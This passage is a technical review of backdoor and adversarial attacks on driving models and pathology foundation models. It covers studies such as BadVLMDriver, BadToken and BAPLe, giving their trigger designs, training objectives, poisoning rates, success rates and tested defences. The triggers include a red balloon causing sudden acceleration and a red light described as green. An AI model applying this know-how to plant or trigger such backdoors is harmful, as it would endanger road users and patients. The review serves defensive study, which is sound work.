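Some experimental systems use a vision-language model to decide what the car should do, in the hope that the model's broad training will help in unusual situations. The model outputs its decision as text, and a conventional planner turns it into control signals. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye et al., 2024) presents BadVLMDriver, a backdoor for such systems. It makes the model output text calling for sudden acceleration or braking when a common object, such as a red balloon, is in view.

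Later attacks changed other parts of the answer. *BadToken* (Yuan, Shi et al., 2025) made a model describe red traffic lights as green. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) used a faint reflection in the image to make the model generate long, irrelevant text before its answer. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang et al., 2026) used a combined trigger of graffiti on a wall and a question in Chinese instead of English.

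The table shows their results on digital images. A false activation occurs when the model gives the attacker's output for an input without the trigger. nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, and DriveLM adds questions and answers to nuScenes images.

| Attack | Victim models | Test images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | False activations | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
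| BadVLMDriver | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | nuScenes | Attacker runs the training | 57–90% | 0–3.7% | Fine-tuning on clean images |
| BadToken, traffic lights | Not stated | 50 images of red lights | Attacker runs the training | 100% | 0% | None in the driving case |
| Reflection | Qwen2-VL, LLaMA-Adapter | DriveLM | 10% | 0–46% | Not reported | None |
| Graffiti and Chinese | DriveVLM in two sizes | DriveLM | 2.5–10% | 75–100% | 0–0.56% | None |

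LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL are foundation models, and LLaMA-Adapter adds image input to a foundation language model. The two models targeted in the graffiti attack are much smaller, with language models of 235 million and 769 million parameters, but they use a pretrained CLIP encoder. Wang and colleagues call them DriveVLM but cite a lightweight question-answering model by Gopalkrishnan, Greer and Trivedi as the source. Ni and colleagues use the same name for a different system by Tian and others, which plans how to drive. The graffiti results therefore apply only to the question-answering model.

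### Backdoors outside the encoder

BadVLMDriver shows that a vision-language model can carry a backdoor even when its encoder is clean. The attacker takes a finished model and trains it on pairs of street images that differ only in the trigger object. Let $x$ be the image without the object, $x+\delta$ the image with it, and $q$ the question. Let $y$ be the original model's answer to $x$, and $y^*$ its answer to $x+\delta$ with the recommended action replaced by the attacker's. Training minimises

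$$L(\theta) = -\alpha \sum \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x+\delta, q) \;-\; (1-\alpha) \sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x, q),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between learning the backdoor and keeping the normal answers.

Without the clean half of each pair, LLaVA recommended the attacker's action on 96% to 100% of ordinary images. When Ni and colleagues used one fixed sentence as the target answer instead of adapting the answers to each scene, false activations rose to between 35% and 83%. They suspect that the model had memorised the sentence.

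LLaVA's image encoder stayed frozen during this training, and only the language model and the connector between the two changed, so a developer who inspected the encoder alone would find nothing wrong. In BadToken, however, freezing the encoder made the attack much less effective. When Yuan and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write "cat" instead of "dog" in captions, they succeeded 98% of the time if they also trained the encoder, but only 26% of the time if they left it frozen.

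The choice of trigger probably explains much of this difference. A CLIP encoder already represents balloons and traffic cones, so the language model can learn to react to them. The caption attack used a small logo in the corner of the image, which the original encoder may hardly represent. The graffiti results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues also kept the encoder frozen, and graffiti without the Chinese question succeeded only 30% of the time on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one.

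### A red light described as green

BadToken changes one word in an otherwise accurate answer. If $y$ is the clean model's description of a scene, the backdoored model should give

$$f(x+\delta) = \begin{cases} y \text{ with "red" replaced by "green"} & \text{if } y \text{ contains "red"}, \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A reader may therefore notice nothing odd in the description. In the systems Yuan and colleagues consider, the model describes the scene, analyses it and then plans, so the wrong colour carries over into the analysis and the plan.

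The trigger in the driving test was a speed limit sign for 50. The backdoored model described the traffic light as green in all 50 images with the sign and in none of the images without it. An unaltered model never made this mistake, with or without the sign. With only 50 images, however, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 94%.

With such a common sign, the attacker would not have to put anything on the road. But the developer's test data would also contain red lights near these signs, so testing would reveal the mistake. To pass an ordinary accuracy test, the backdoor needs a rarer trigger.

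Yuan and colleagues tested defences only on captions. After further training on 2,000 clean examples, the dog-to-cat attack still succeeded 87% of the time, but the model also began to write "cat" for 30% of the dogs in images without the trigger, which a user would probably notice. Another defence blurred each image and reconstructed it before it reached the model. This lowered the average success rate across four kinds of trigger from 93% to 50%.

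### Longer answers instead of wrong ones

The reflection attack makes the model put a long, irrelevant passage before its answer, either a story or a notice that the model needs an update, but leaves the answer largely intact. Liu and colleagues overlaid faint images of people, birds and various vehicles on front-camera pictures to imitate reflections in a windscreen. Because real windscreens also reflect things, such a trigger would not look suspicious in the training data.

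The attack was much less reliable than the others. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the story appeared in 0% to 22% of Qwen2-VL's answers to triggered images, depending on the reflected object, and the update notice in 12% to 46%. For LLaMA-Adapter, the story appeared in 13% to 28% of answers and the notice in 22% to 43%. The study's overall quality score ranged from 27 to 54 out of 100 for Qwen2-VL, but was about 57 for every version of LLaMA-Adapter. A buyer might have rejected some of these Qwen2-VL models for their low scores, without knowing about the backdoor.

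The attack succeeded much more often at higher poisoning rates. With a bicycle as the reflection and the update notice as the target, LLaMA-Adapter's attack success rate was 3% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 43% at 10% and 71% at 20%. The figures for the story and the notice are identical to two decimal places at every rate except 10%, so they probably don't come from separate measurements.

A trigger learned from one camera also worked in another, though less often. In one test, the attack succeeded 43% of the time when the reflection appeared in the front camera, where the model had learned it, and 37% of the time when it appeared in the rear camera.

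Liu and colleagues measured the delay in words, not seconds. In one case, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 words to 229. If a model produced 20 words a second, the extra 52 words would take 2.6 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 36 metres in that time. But the normal answer would already take almost nine seconds. A system that waits for the whole answer is too slow for emergency braking even without a backdoor, so the attack matters mainly for slower decisions, such as when to change lanes. Limiting the length of answers would prevent much of the added delay.

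### What the graffiti contributes

Wang and colleagues' attack on the larger model succeeded 75% of the time with 2.5% of the training data poisoned, 95% with 5% and 100% with 10%. They incorrectly report the average of these rates, 90%, as the success rate with 10% poisoned.

These numbers probably come from few examples. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with testing on 20 triggered examples. The smaller model's false-activation rates are consistent with zero to four errors in 180 to 195 clean examples. With 20 examples, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

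Most of the attack's success comes from the Chinese question. On its own, the question reached an average success rate of 85% on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one, where the full attack reached only 90%. In most cars, the system's own software would write the question, so someone who paints a wall couldn't choose its language. The attack therefore also needs access to the software or a passenger who asks in Chinese. Wang and colleagues added the graffiti to the images digitally, so they didn't test paint on a real wall.

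They conclude that the backdoor improves the model's ordinary answers, which would make it harder to notice, but only some measures improved. For the smaller model, a score based on matching words rose from 62.0 to 65.5 at the highest poisoning rate, while two other scores for similarity to the reference answers fell, from 72.0 to 70.1 and from 3.20 to 3.07.

### Balloons on real streets

Ni and colleagues also tested BadVLMDriver on more than 100 photographs of real scenes, which they took themselves or found online. When shown 100 pictures of people holding a balloon, the backdoored LLaVA model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The photographs varied in distance and surroundings, so this is much stronger evidence that physical triggers work than the single stop sign that Gu and colleagues photographed. The attack failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one with many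 bicycles.

The attacker had trained the model only on edited images, with objects inserted by an image generator. A backdoor learned from edited images can therefore respond to real objects. The success rate was slightly higher on real photographs than on edited nuScenes images, where it was 89.5% in the study's main results and 83.3% in a later comparison.

The success rate varied between objects and models. With a fire hydrant as the trigger, LLaVA recommended acceleration in 58% of the edited images. MiniGPT-4 was less vulnerable on average, perhaps because its language model stayed fixed during training. On general question-answering tests, LLaVA's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

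Even a low rate of false activations may be noticeable on the road. In the main results, the balloon backdoor made LLaVA recommend sudden acceleration for 1.1% of ordinary images. If a car queried the model once a second and the errors were spread evenly, this would happen about 40 times an hour. At the 0.3% rate reported in the later comparison, it would happen about 11 times an hour. A test drive of a few hours could therefore expose such a model, even if nobody knew the trigger.

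Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned the football-trigger version of LLaVA on 3,000 clean images from nuScenes's rear camera, which reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. They argue that this defense is impractical for companies that rely on other people's models, because it takes about as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. But 3,000 images is not many for a company that records its own drives. The test covered only one trigger and one model, so it doesn't show that other backdoored versions would be as easy to repair.

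*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) is an early study of physical triggers in lane detection, which tells a car where the edges of its lane are. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, describe attacks on lane detection as using fixed visual patterns to make the network misplace points along the lane. They argue that visual triggers in general are hard to use on a road, because a pattern that works from one position can fail when the angle, distance or light changes. Ni and colleagues' photographs partly address this objection for familiar objects, but each one shows a single moment, not the changing view from a moving car.

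### Poisoned predictions of other cars' paths

A planner needs the current positions of other cars and a forecast of where they will go. Trajectory predictors make this forecast from each vehicle's recent path and a map of the lanes. They are small, single-task models rather than foundation models, but they are a useful comparison because an attacker can trigger a backdoor in them through a car's movements.

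Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, poisoned 5% of the training examples in their main tests. In each poisoned example, a nearby car follows a false future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. The attacker bends the lanes on the map to match this path, so that it looks plausible. The attacker designs the poison on a different model, without seeing the victim's.

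Since a path is not right or wrong in the way a label is, they defined success by the distance between the predicted and the true path. Let $e_b$ be this error for the backdoored model and $e_c$ the error for a clean model, both measured on the same triggered example. The attack succeeds if

$$e_b(x+\delta) - e_c(x+\delta) > 1 \text{ metre}.$$

A lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has about 1 metre of room on each side. The comparison with a clean model also excludes any error that the unusual movement would cause without a backdoor. But any large enough error counts as a successful attack, even if the predicted path is not the one the attacker wanted.

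The attack had its strongest results on HiVT, a predictor tested on the Argoverse driving dataset. A clean HiVT model missed a car's position three seconds ahead by 0.96 metres on average. The backdoored model missed it by 1.04 metres without the trigger and 5.21 metres with it, and the attack succeeded in 93% of cases. On nuScenes, where models predict six seconds ahead, the attack on a predictor called PGP succeeded in 83% of cases by the same measure.

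Some victims would have noticed the attack because their models became less accurate on ordinary examples. MMTransformer's final error on these examples rose from 1.08 metres to between 2.31 and 2.61 metres, depending on which model the attacker used to design the poison. On HiVT, using four attacking cars instead of one made the trigger work in 98% of cases, measured by the average error along the path, but the share of ordinary examples on which the model stayed within half a metre of the clean model's error fell from 95% to 71%.

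Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested one defence, which limits the influence of unusual examples during training and adds noise. It lowered the attack's success rate from 91% to 89% on HiVT and from 79% to 74% on MMTransformer, again measured by the average error along the path. The tests used recorded scenes, so no car reacted to the wrong predictions. A planner might brake if the model falsely predicts that another car is about to cut in, but failing to predict a real cut-in could be more dangerous.

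### Closed-loop driving with other vehicles as the trigger

The attack by Chen and colleagues comes closest to an attack on a moving car. It targets driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learn which actions bring high rewards from a fixed set of recorded drives. The agents control steering and throttle in the MetaDrive simulator, where they have to reach a destination without crashing. They aren't foundation models, and they have no image encoder from which to inherit a backdoor, because their input is a list of numbers for the car's heading, speed and LiDAR-based surroundings.

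In one example, the trigger is two cars passing the victim at the same time, one on each side, and the victim responds by suddenly turning left. The attacker supplies altered training drives in which this manoeuvre follows the trigger and earns a high reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that an outside contractor who labels driving data could do this. They note that the makers of nuScenes credit an outside company with labelling, so the opportunity exists in practice.

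The trigger must be precise in both space and time. Chen and colleagues express it in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this car eventually enters that region". For $m$ attacking cars, a simple trigger has the form

$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{F}_{[s_i,\,e_i]}\big(\text{car } i \text{ is in region } R_i\big),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time between $s_i$ and $e_i$" and the large $\wedge$ means that the condition must hold for every car. A score shows how closely a simulated manoeuvre meets the condition, which lets the attacker separate real triggers from near misses.

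An agent whose backdoor was triggered by two passing cars also reacted to one, because the two situations produce similar input. Chen and colleagues therefore added near misses, drives in which one car passes and the agent continues normally. The images without an object in BadVLMDriver serve the same purpose. Without such counterexamples, either backdoor would soon be noticed in ordinary use.

The study tested five agents and six combinations of trigger and unsafe action, and reports that the attack was effective. Because the agents output control commands, the experiment shows that a backdoor can produce a dangerous manoeuvre in simulation, not only a wrong answer. It doesn't show that the same would happen in a system where a separate planner or safety check can override the model.

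### From a wrong answer to a control command

Suppose BadVLMDriver is used against a system of that kind. The car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a person with a red balloon, and the vision-language model outputs sudden acceleration as the safe action. The planner raises its target speed and keeps the car in its lane. The controller converts the new speed into a throttle command, and the car speeds up. The table shows where other parts of the system could interrupt this sequence.

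| Stage | Output with the backdoor active | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Advice to accelerate | Comparison with answers from earlier frames or from an independent model |
| Planner | Higher target speed | Rule against any speed at which the car could not stop in time |
| Controller | Throttle command | Emergency braking based on radar or LiDAR |

A rule for the planner could use the stopping distance. For a car at speed $v$ with a reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $b$, the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle must satisfy

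$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d.$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres. If a person is 20 metres away, the planner must brake whatever the vision-language model recommends. This rule works only if the system measures the distance $d$ to the person without the compromised encoder, for example by radar or LiDAR.

Comparing sensors would not stop every backdoor. When BadToken makes the model identify a red light as green, radar may not reveal the error, because it cannot detect colour and the junction may be empty. A map can show the planner where a traffic light is but not its current colour. The system would need a separate traffic-light detector with its own encoder, or a rule that makes the car slow down when the two disagree. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, every sensor correctly detects the other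 cars, so comparing sensors would not reveal the trigger. A check on the resulting manoeuvre could still reject a turn into an occupied lane.

Temporal smoothing, which combines the answers from several frames, can even help the attacker. Suppose the planner follows the majority of five answers and each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability

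$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

| Wrong answers per frame | Wrong majority of five |
|---|---|
| 92% (balloon, real photographs) | 99.5% |
| 28% (a typical reflection result) | 14% |
| 1.1% (balloon backdoor, no trigger) | 0.001% |

Smoothing weakens attacks that succeed less than half the time and strengthens those that succeed more often. It also removes almost all false activations, which would otherwise help a developer notice the backdoor. Real frames aren't independent, because the same balloon stays in view, so smoothing would weaken or strengthen attacks less in practice. It is more useful against a trigger that the camera sees only briefly.

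None of the four studies of vision-language models tested these safeguards. They scored the text of the answer, without a planner that could act on it or reject it. The share of encounters that lead to a wrong manoeuvre is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that get past the rest of the system. For the balloon, the attack success rate was 92% on real photographs, but Ni and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers would get past the rest of the system.

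## Experiments on pathology models

Backdoor experiments on tissue images have so far tested only single tiles. In BAPLe (2024), an attacker who adapts a clean foundation model for a hospital plants a backdoor with a handful of poisoned images. No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in a large pathology encoder such as UNI, Virchow or GigaPath, or to have measured how any backdoored pathology encoder affects the result for a whole slide. The best way to estimate that effect is with arithmetic and studies of failures not caused by backdoors.

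### A poisoned prompt from a service provider

In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked medical models that match images with text, as CLIP does. One was PLIP, which was trained on tissue images and text from Twitter. In their scenario, a hospital sends a few labelled images to a malicious service provider and asks it to tune a model to the hospital's task. The provider has the model's weights but little data or computing power, so it freezes both the image and text encoders.

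PLIP can classify tiles zero-shot, by matching them with short texts such as "a histopathology image of" followed by the name of a tissue. The result depends on the wording, so developers often replace the handwritten words with a few vectors that they train on labelled examples. This is called prompt tuning. If $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $P$ the learned prompt, the score of class $k$ for a tile $x$ is

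$$s_k(x) = \cos\big(f(x),\, g(P, k)\big).$$

BAPLe trains the prompt and the trigger $\delta$ together by minimising

$$L(P,\delta) = \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(s(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(s(x+\delta),\, t\big),$$

where $\ell$ penalises a wrong answer, $y$ is the correct class and $t$ the attacker's. The trigger consists of faint noise over the whole image and a small logo or piece of text. The noise moves the tile's embedding, while the prompt moves the text embeddings that the model compares it with. The learned prompt sits inside the model, as Hanif and colleagues explained to a reviewer, so the hospital's staff never type it and use the model as they would a clean one.

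The most detailed results are for PLIP on the Kather collection, which has nine classes of colon tissue. The training set had 288 images, 32 per class. With a prompt tuned without the backdoor, the model classified 90.8% of ordinary test images correctly. With a prompt poisoned for one target class, it classified 91.3% correctly and gave the attacker's label for 99.9% of triggered images. Across all nine target classes, this attack success rate ranged from 96.9% to 99.9%, with an average of 98.7%.

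Hanif and colleagues report 8 poisoned images and a poisoning rate of 5%, but 8 of 288 is 2.8%, and 5% would be about 14 images. The table uses their stated rates.

| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | – |
| 1% | 90.9% | 58.6% |
| 2% | 91.3% | 71.9% |
| 3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 84.7% | 100% |

With 1% of the training images poisoned, or about three images, the attack still succeeded more than half the time. If the nine classes were equally common, about 11 percentage points of that success rate would come from images already in the target class, and the trigger would have changed the label of slightly more than half of the others. With two training images per class, the success rate was 0.8%, probably because 5% of 18 images is less than one.

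An attacker with the same small training set could also fine-tune all of PLIP. With the BadNets method, this succeeded 89.3% of the time, so prompt tuning is more effective here but not essential. In six tests on chest X-rays with two other models, BAPLe succeeded at least 96.5% of the time. In one of these tests, however, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a hospital could have noticed.

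Hanif and colleagues don't report a control showing how often the trigger succeeds against PLIP with a prompt tuned on clean data. Because the image encoder is clean, the noise moves a tile's embedding by the same amount in every copy of PLIP, and part of the attack's success may be that of an ordinary adversarial example. But the logo alone reached a success rate of 82.8%, compared with 93.7% for the noise alone. The logo wasn't optimised and would be unlikely to push tiles towards one particular tissue in a clean model, so much of the response must come from the poisoned prompt.

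### Access to the images, and who is affected

The attacker needs access to the hospital's images as well as its prompt. BAPLe's noise consists of slight changes to individual pixels, which have to line up with the tile that the encoder receives. Scanning would blur, recolour and shift a pattern printed on the glass, and the software would then cut the image into tiles at places the attacker can't predict. Someone therefore has to alter the digital image after the scan. The logo is less sensitive to position, with a success rate of at least 97.0% in each of nine positions, but Hanif and colleagues added it digitally too.

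A provider that runs the whole analysis on its own servers could easily add the trigger, but it would not need a backdoor because it could falsify the results directly. The attack makes more sense for a provider that delivers only the prompt and has an accomplice, or malicious software, in the hospital's image archive. One of the three senior reviewers who assessed BAPLe for a medical imaging conference doubted that such a situation is realistic and recommended rejection, arguing that adversarial attacks are ["not a common concern in medical imaging"]. The other two recommended acceptance, and the conference published the paper. Another reviewer asked whether the attack gets past existing defences, a question Hanif and colleagues left to future work.

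A poisoned prompt normally affects one client, because the attacker trains only about 0.1% of the model's parameters and leaves the encoders unchanged. The victim can remove the backdoor by discarding the prompt. A hospital that puts its own classifier or slide aggregator on PLIP's image encoder never uses the prompt. The backdoor spreads further only if the provider publishes the prompt, or a complete model containing it, and others adopt it.

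Later work has not shown whether results on tiles carry over to whole slides. The Poison-then-Hide experiment on lymph-node images also used single tiles. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes backdoor attacks on medical imaging as an established research area, but an earlier attack it cites as an example covers skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopy, not tissue slides.

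### From one tile to the result for a slide

Suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles. Each tile scores 1 if its embedding looks like tumour and 0 if it looks healthy, and the slide is classified as tumour if the weighted average of these scores exceeds 0.5. An attacker adds a trigger to one tile of a healthy slide, and the backdoored encoder gives that tile a tumour embedding. If all tiles count equally, the slide's score is 0.0001, and the attacker would have to add the trigger to 5,001 tiles to change the classification.

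An attention layer instead calculates a relevance score $r$ for each tile from its embedding and turns the scores into weights. If every healthy tile has a score of 0, the triggered tile's weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + 9{,}999}.$$

| Relevance score of the triggered tile | Its weight | Result for the slide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | No tumour |
| 5 | 1.5% | No tumour |
| 9.3 | 52% | Tumour |
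| 12 | 94% | Tumour |

The hospital trains the aggregator that gives each tile a relevance score, so an attacker who controls only the encoder can't choose these scores. But an aggregator that can find a small tumour has to give tumour-like tiles a high score, and a backdoor that imitates a tumour tile would get the same score.

Hiding a tumour is harder because the attacker has to make almost every tumour tile look healthy. If a slide has 100 tumour tiles, each with a relevance score of 9, they together have 98.8% of the weight. When the trigger makes one of them look healthy, the other 99 still have 98.8%. Even two remaining tumour tiles have 62% of the weight, so the slide still counts as "tumour" until the attacker has changed 99 of the 100. A single healthy-looking tile could outweigh all the tumour tiles only with a relevance score above 13.6, and nothing in honest training would teach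 the aggregator to give it one.

Two studies, neither involving a backdoor, have changed a single tile and measured the effect on the prediction for the whole slide. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo (2024) built detectors for breast cancer metastases from five pathology encoders with attention layers on top. They added one genuine tumour tile, 128 micrometres wide, to each of 80 tumour-free slides. The detectors based on REMEDIS, Phikon and RetCCL reported a metastasis in all 80 slides. The CTransPath detector missed it in 35% of the slides and the UNI detector in 41%, although the UNI detector had made no mistakes on the original test slides.

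The added tile may have been unusually clear. The RetCCL detector detected it every time, but detected only 63% of the cases in which Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added entire tumours from other slides. When they tried tumour tiles from other slides one at a time, many did not change the result. Whether a triggered tile changes the result would therefore depend on which tumour embedding the attacker imitates and which encoder the hospital uses.

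In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) added faint noise to one randomly chosen tile per slide, about 0.1% of the total. This is an adversarial attack on unaltered models. The attacker knows the weights of the encoder and the aggregator but not the final classifier, and computes new noise for each slide to move its embedding as far as possible. The table shows accuracy before and after one of the four versions of the attack.

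| Model | Tumour detection | Type of kidney cancer | Oestrogen receptor status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.3% → 51.3% | 96.4% → 93.6% | 87.6% → 87.5% |
| PRISM | 95.3% → 45.4% | 90.0% → 44.4% | 83.3% → 57.1% |
| TITAN | 98.3% → 41.8% | 94.5% → 79.1% | 85.6% → 80.2% |

Liu and colleagues report losses of up to 20%, but their results include much larger ones, up to 61.65 percentage points for PRISM on brain tumour types. One tile can therefore control a slide's result in some models and tasks but have almost no influence in others. Their attack also succeeded more often on normal slides than on tumour slides, which fits the arithmetic above.

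The three models in this study combine an encoder with a pretrained aggregator, and users typically keep the two together. An attacker who released an altered pair could first test the attack on almost the whole pipeline from tile to slide, whereas one who alters only a tile encoder has to guess how each hospital's aggregator will weight the triggered tiles.

### Noise patterns that work on unaltered encoders

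*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for one noise pattern that disrupts any tissue image, which is an adversarial attack on clean encoders, not a backdoor. The researchers calculated the pattern on UNI2-h, a version of UNI, to make the embedding of each altered image as different as possible from that of the original.

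On colon tissue with nine classes, adding the pattern to the images cut the accuracy of a classifier built on UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to guessing. The pattern also worked on encoders that were not used to design it. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with GigaPath, the encoder from the whole-slide system by Xu and colleagues. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Calculating the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes.

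These encoders are already sensitive to certain faint patterns. An attacker could build a backdoor from such a pattern with smaller changes to the weights, much as BadVision does with general encoders. However, a backdoor has to make the model assign images to one chosen class, and the universal pattern causes errors spread across many classes.

Wang and colleagues also tested whole slides with SlideChat, a model that answers questions about them. They calculated a noise pattern for SlideChat's own tile encoder and added it to the slide's tiles. Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. For oestrogen receptor status, which helps doctors choose a breast cancer treatment, it fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining the tiles does not cancel out the effect of the noise. Some of the effect does remain, but an overall loss of five points with noise across the slide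 is small compared with the losses on single tiles, and SlideChat was often wrong even without the noise.

### Pen marks, stray tissue and hospital signatures

A trigger could also be something that occurs in routine laboratory work, such as a pathologist's pen mark or a fragment of another patient's tissue on a slide. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues simulated both digitally, though neither test involved a backdoor.

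In one experiment, researchers placed a blue square, 768 micrometres wide, on every tumour-free slide in a metastasis dataset to imitate a pen mark. They then trained an attention layer on embeddings from UNI. The model classified the test slides perfectly, but it had learned to detect the square. Removing the tumour from slides that contained one did not change the prediction.

This is the closest existing experiment to a backdoor in a slide aggregator. Although the encoder was clean and the mark covered an area of only about 36 tiles, the mark determined the result for the whole slide. But every tumour-free slide had the mark, so the model never had to learn what an unmarked tumour-free slide looks like, and a test on ordinary slides would probably have exposed its reliance on the mark. A real attacker would have to be more selective, marking and falsely labelling only a few slides. Nobody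 appears to have tested whether an aggregator learns the mark under those conditions. *CaMIL*, by Chen, Sun and Zhao, describes slide aggregators as prone to learning false associations, such as a reliance on colour, which suggests that one might do so.

Foreign tissue had a weaker effect. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took fatty tissue from a slide on which one detector had missed the tumour and added it to 48 other slides with tumours. The detectors then missed between one and five of these tumours, depending on the encoder. Tumour-free tissue from the rim around a tumour could also make a healthy slide look positive. With the UNI detector, the rims from 10 of 49 slides usually had this effect. Stray tissue could therefore serve as a trigger, but without an altered model it would be unreliable, especially for hiding a tumour.

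An attacker could use a hospital's signature in the embeddings as a backdoor trigger without adding anything to the slide. De Jong and colleagues show that the embeddings already contain this information. Every tile from the hospital carries the signature, so averaging would not dilute it. If all 10,000 embeddings shift in the same direction by the same amount, their average shifts by that amount too. But such a backdoor would make the model fail on all or most slides from that hospital, so a trial there would reveal the failure, though not necessarily its cause.

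### Where a trigger could enter

Wang and colleagues map where an attacker could tamper with images between the glass slide and the archive. They distinguish changes made before the scan, such as a microscopic pattern etched into slides or coverslips during manufacture, from changes made to the file afterwards. The table combines their map with the experiments above.

| Point of entry | Possible trigger | Evidence |
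|---|---|---|
| Tissue and staining | Stray tissue, unusual stain | Tissue added digitally, clean encoders |
| Glass slide or coverslip | Pen mark, etched pattern | Pen mark simulated digitally; etched pattern only proposed |
| Scanner | The scanner's own signature, or noise added by its software | Signatures found in embeddings, no attack |
| Transfer, archive or web portal | Pixel noise, logo | BAPLe on tiles; adversarial noise on tiles and slides |

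The only backdoor in the table, in the last row, requires access to computers but not to the laboratory. Remote second opinions give attackers more opportunities because patients or doctors may upload slides from their own devices. The triggers in the other rows would be easier to explain away as accidents, but none of the experiments used a tampered physical slide.

### Stain normalisation, rescanning and the pathologist's review

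Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of an image to a common reference so that slides from different laboratories look more alike. It could weaken a trigger that consists of an unusual colour, but it would probably do less against fine noise or a logo, since it leaves most of the detail within a tile in place. No one seems to have tested it against a pathology backdoor. Wang and colleagues added their noise after colour normalisation, so their results don't show whether normalisation would remove it.

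They also tested blurring, another kind of image processing. Blurring each tile removed much of the noise pattern's effect, but it also removed detail that a diagnosis needs. When they recalculated the pattern to account for the blur, accuracy again dropped sharply, both on UNI2-h and on encoders the attacker had never used. This is a reason not to rely on image processing as a defence, since an attacker who knows a hospital's normalisation method could try to adjust the pattern in the same way.

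Rescanning the glass slide produces a new file without any changes made to the old one, so it should remove BAPLe's trigger unless the attacker can alter the new file too. Rescanning can't remove stray tissue or an etched pattern, and the same scanner will leave the same signature again. Wang and colleagues propose using these differences to find the source of a detector's alarm. The hospital first rescans the slide. If the alarm stops, the fault is in the digital systems. If it continues, scanning a slide known to be clean shows whether the scanner or the patient's slide is responsible.

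The experiments tested only the detector. The better of two versions recognised 99.78% of images with the universal noise and wrongly flagged 0.48% of clean ones. On a clean slide with 10,000 tiles, that would mean about 48 false alarms, so a hospital could not rescan every slide with a flagged tile. The detector was also trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on, but a hospital would not have examples of an attacker's trigger. A hospital could instead rescan a random sample of slides and compare the model's answers on the two scans, but this would find an attack only if the sample included triggered slides.

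Pathologists can't be expected to see the trigger. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) fooled an accurate tumour classifier with changes that trained pathologists could not perceive. But faint noise leaves the tissue looking the same, so a pathologist can still notice that the model's answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues consider this disagreement between human and model the ultimate safeguard, though they did not test how often pathologists would overrule a false result.

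How well the safeguard works probably depends on how the hospital uses the software. If pathologists examine every slide before they see the model's answer, a backdoor can do little harm. If they use the software to choose which slides to examine closely, a tumour hidden by the backdoor may get less attention, while a false alarm gets more. The arithmetic and the single-tile experiments suggest that false alarms are easier to cause than missed tumours, so review is more likely to catch the easier attack.

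Review by a pathologist offers less protection when the answer isn't visible in the tissue. Pathologists normally determine oestrogen receptor status with a separate stain, and can't reliably read it from the standard slide that the model uses. A hospital that used the model instead of the stain would have nothing to check the model's answer against. Heat maps of the model's attention don't solve this problem. In the experiment with the blue square, the map highlighted the tumours as if the model were using them, and a pathologist who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

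## Tests of methods that inspect or repair a model before use

A developer can inspect a downloaded model for backdoors before using it, or alter it to remove any that might be there. These methods differ from stain normalisation, rescanning and human review, which act on images or answers once a model is in use. Cryptographers have proved that inspection can't always find a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

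Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who pays a company to train a classifier. A malicious company delivers a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ gives nearly the same results on backdoored classifiers as on honestly trained ones, $h$:

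$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[T(h)=1]\big| \approx 0,$$

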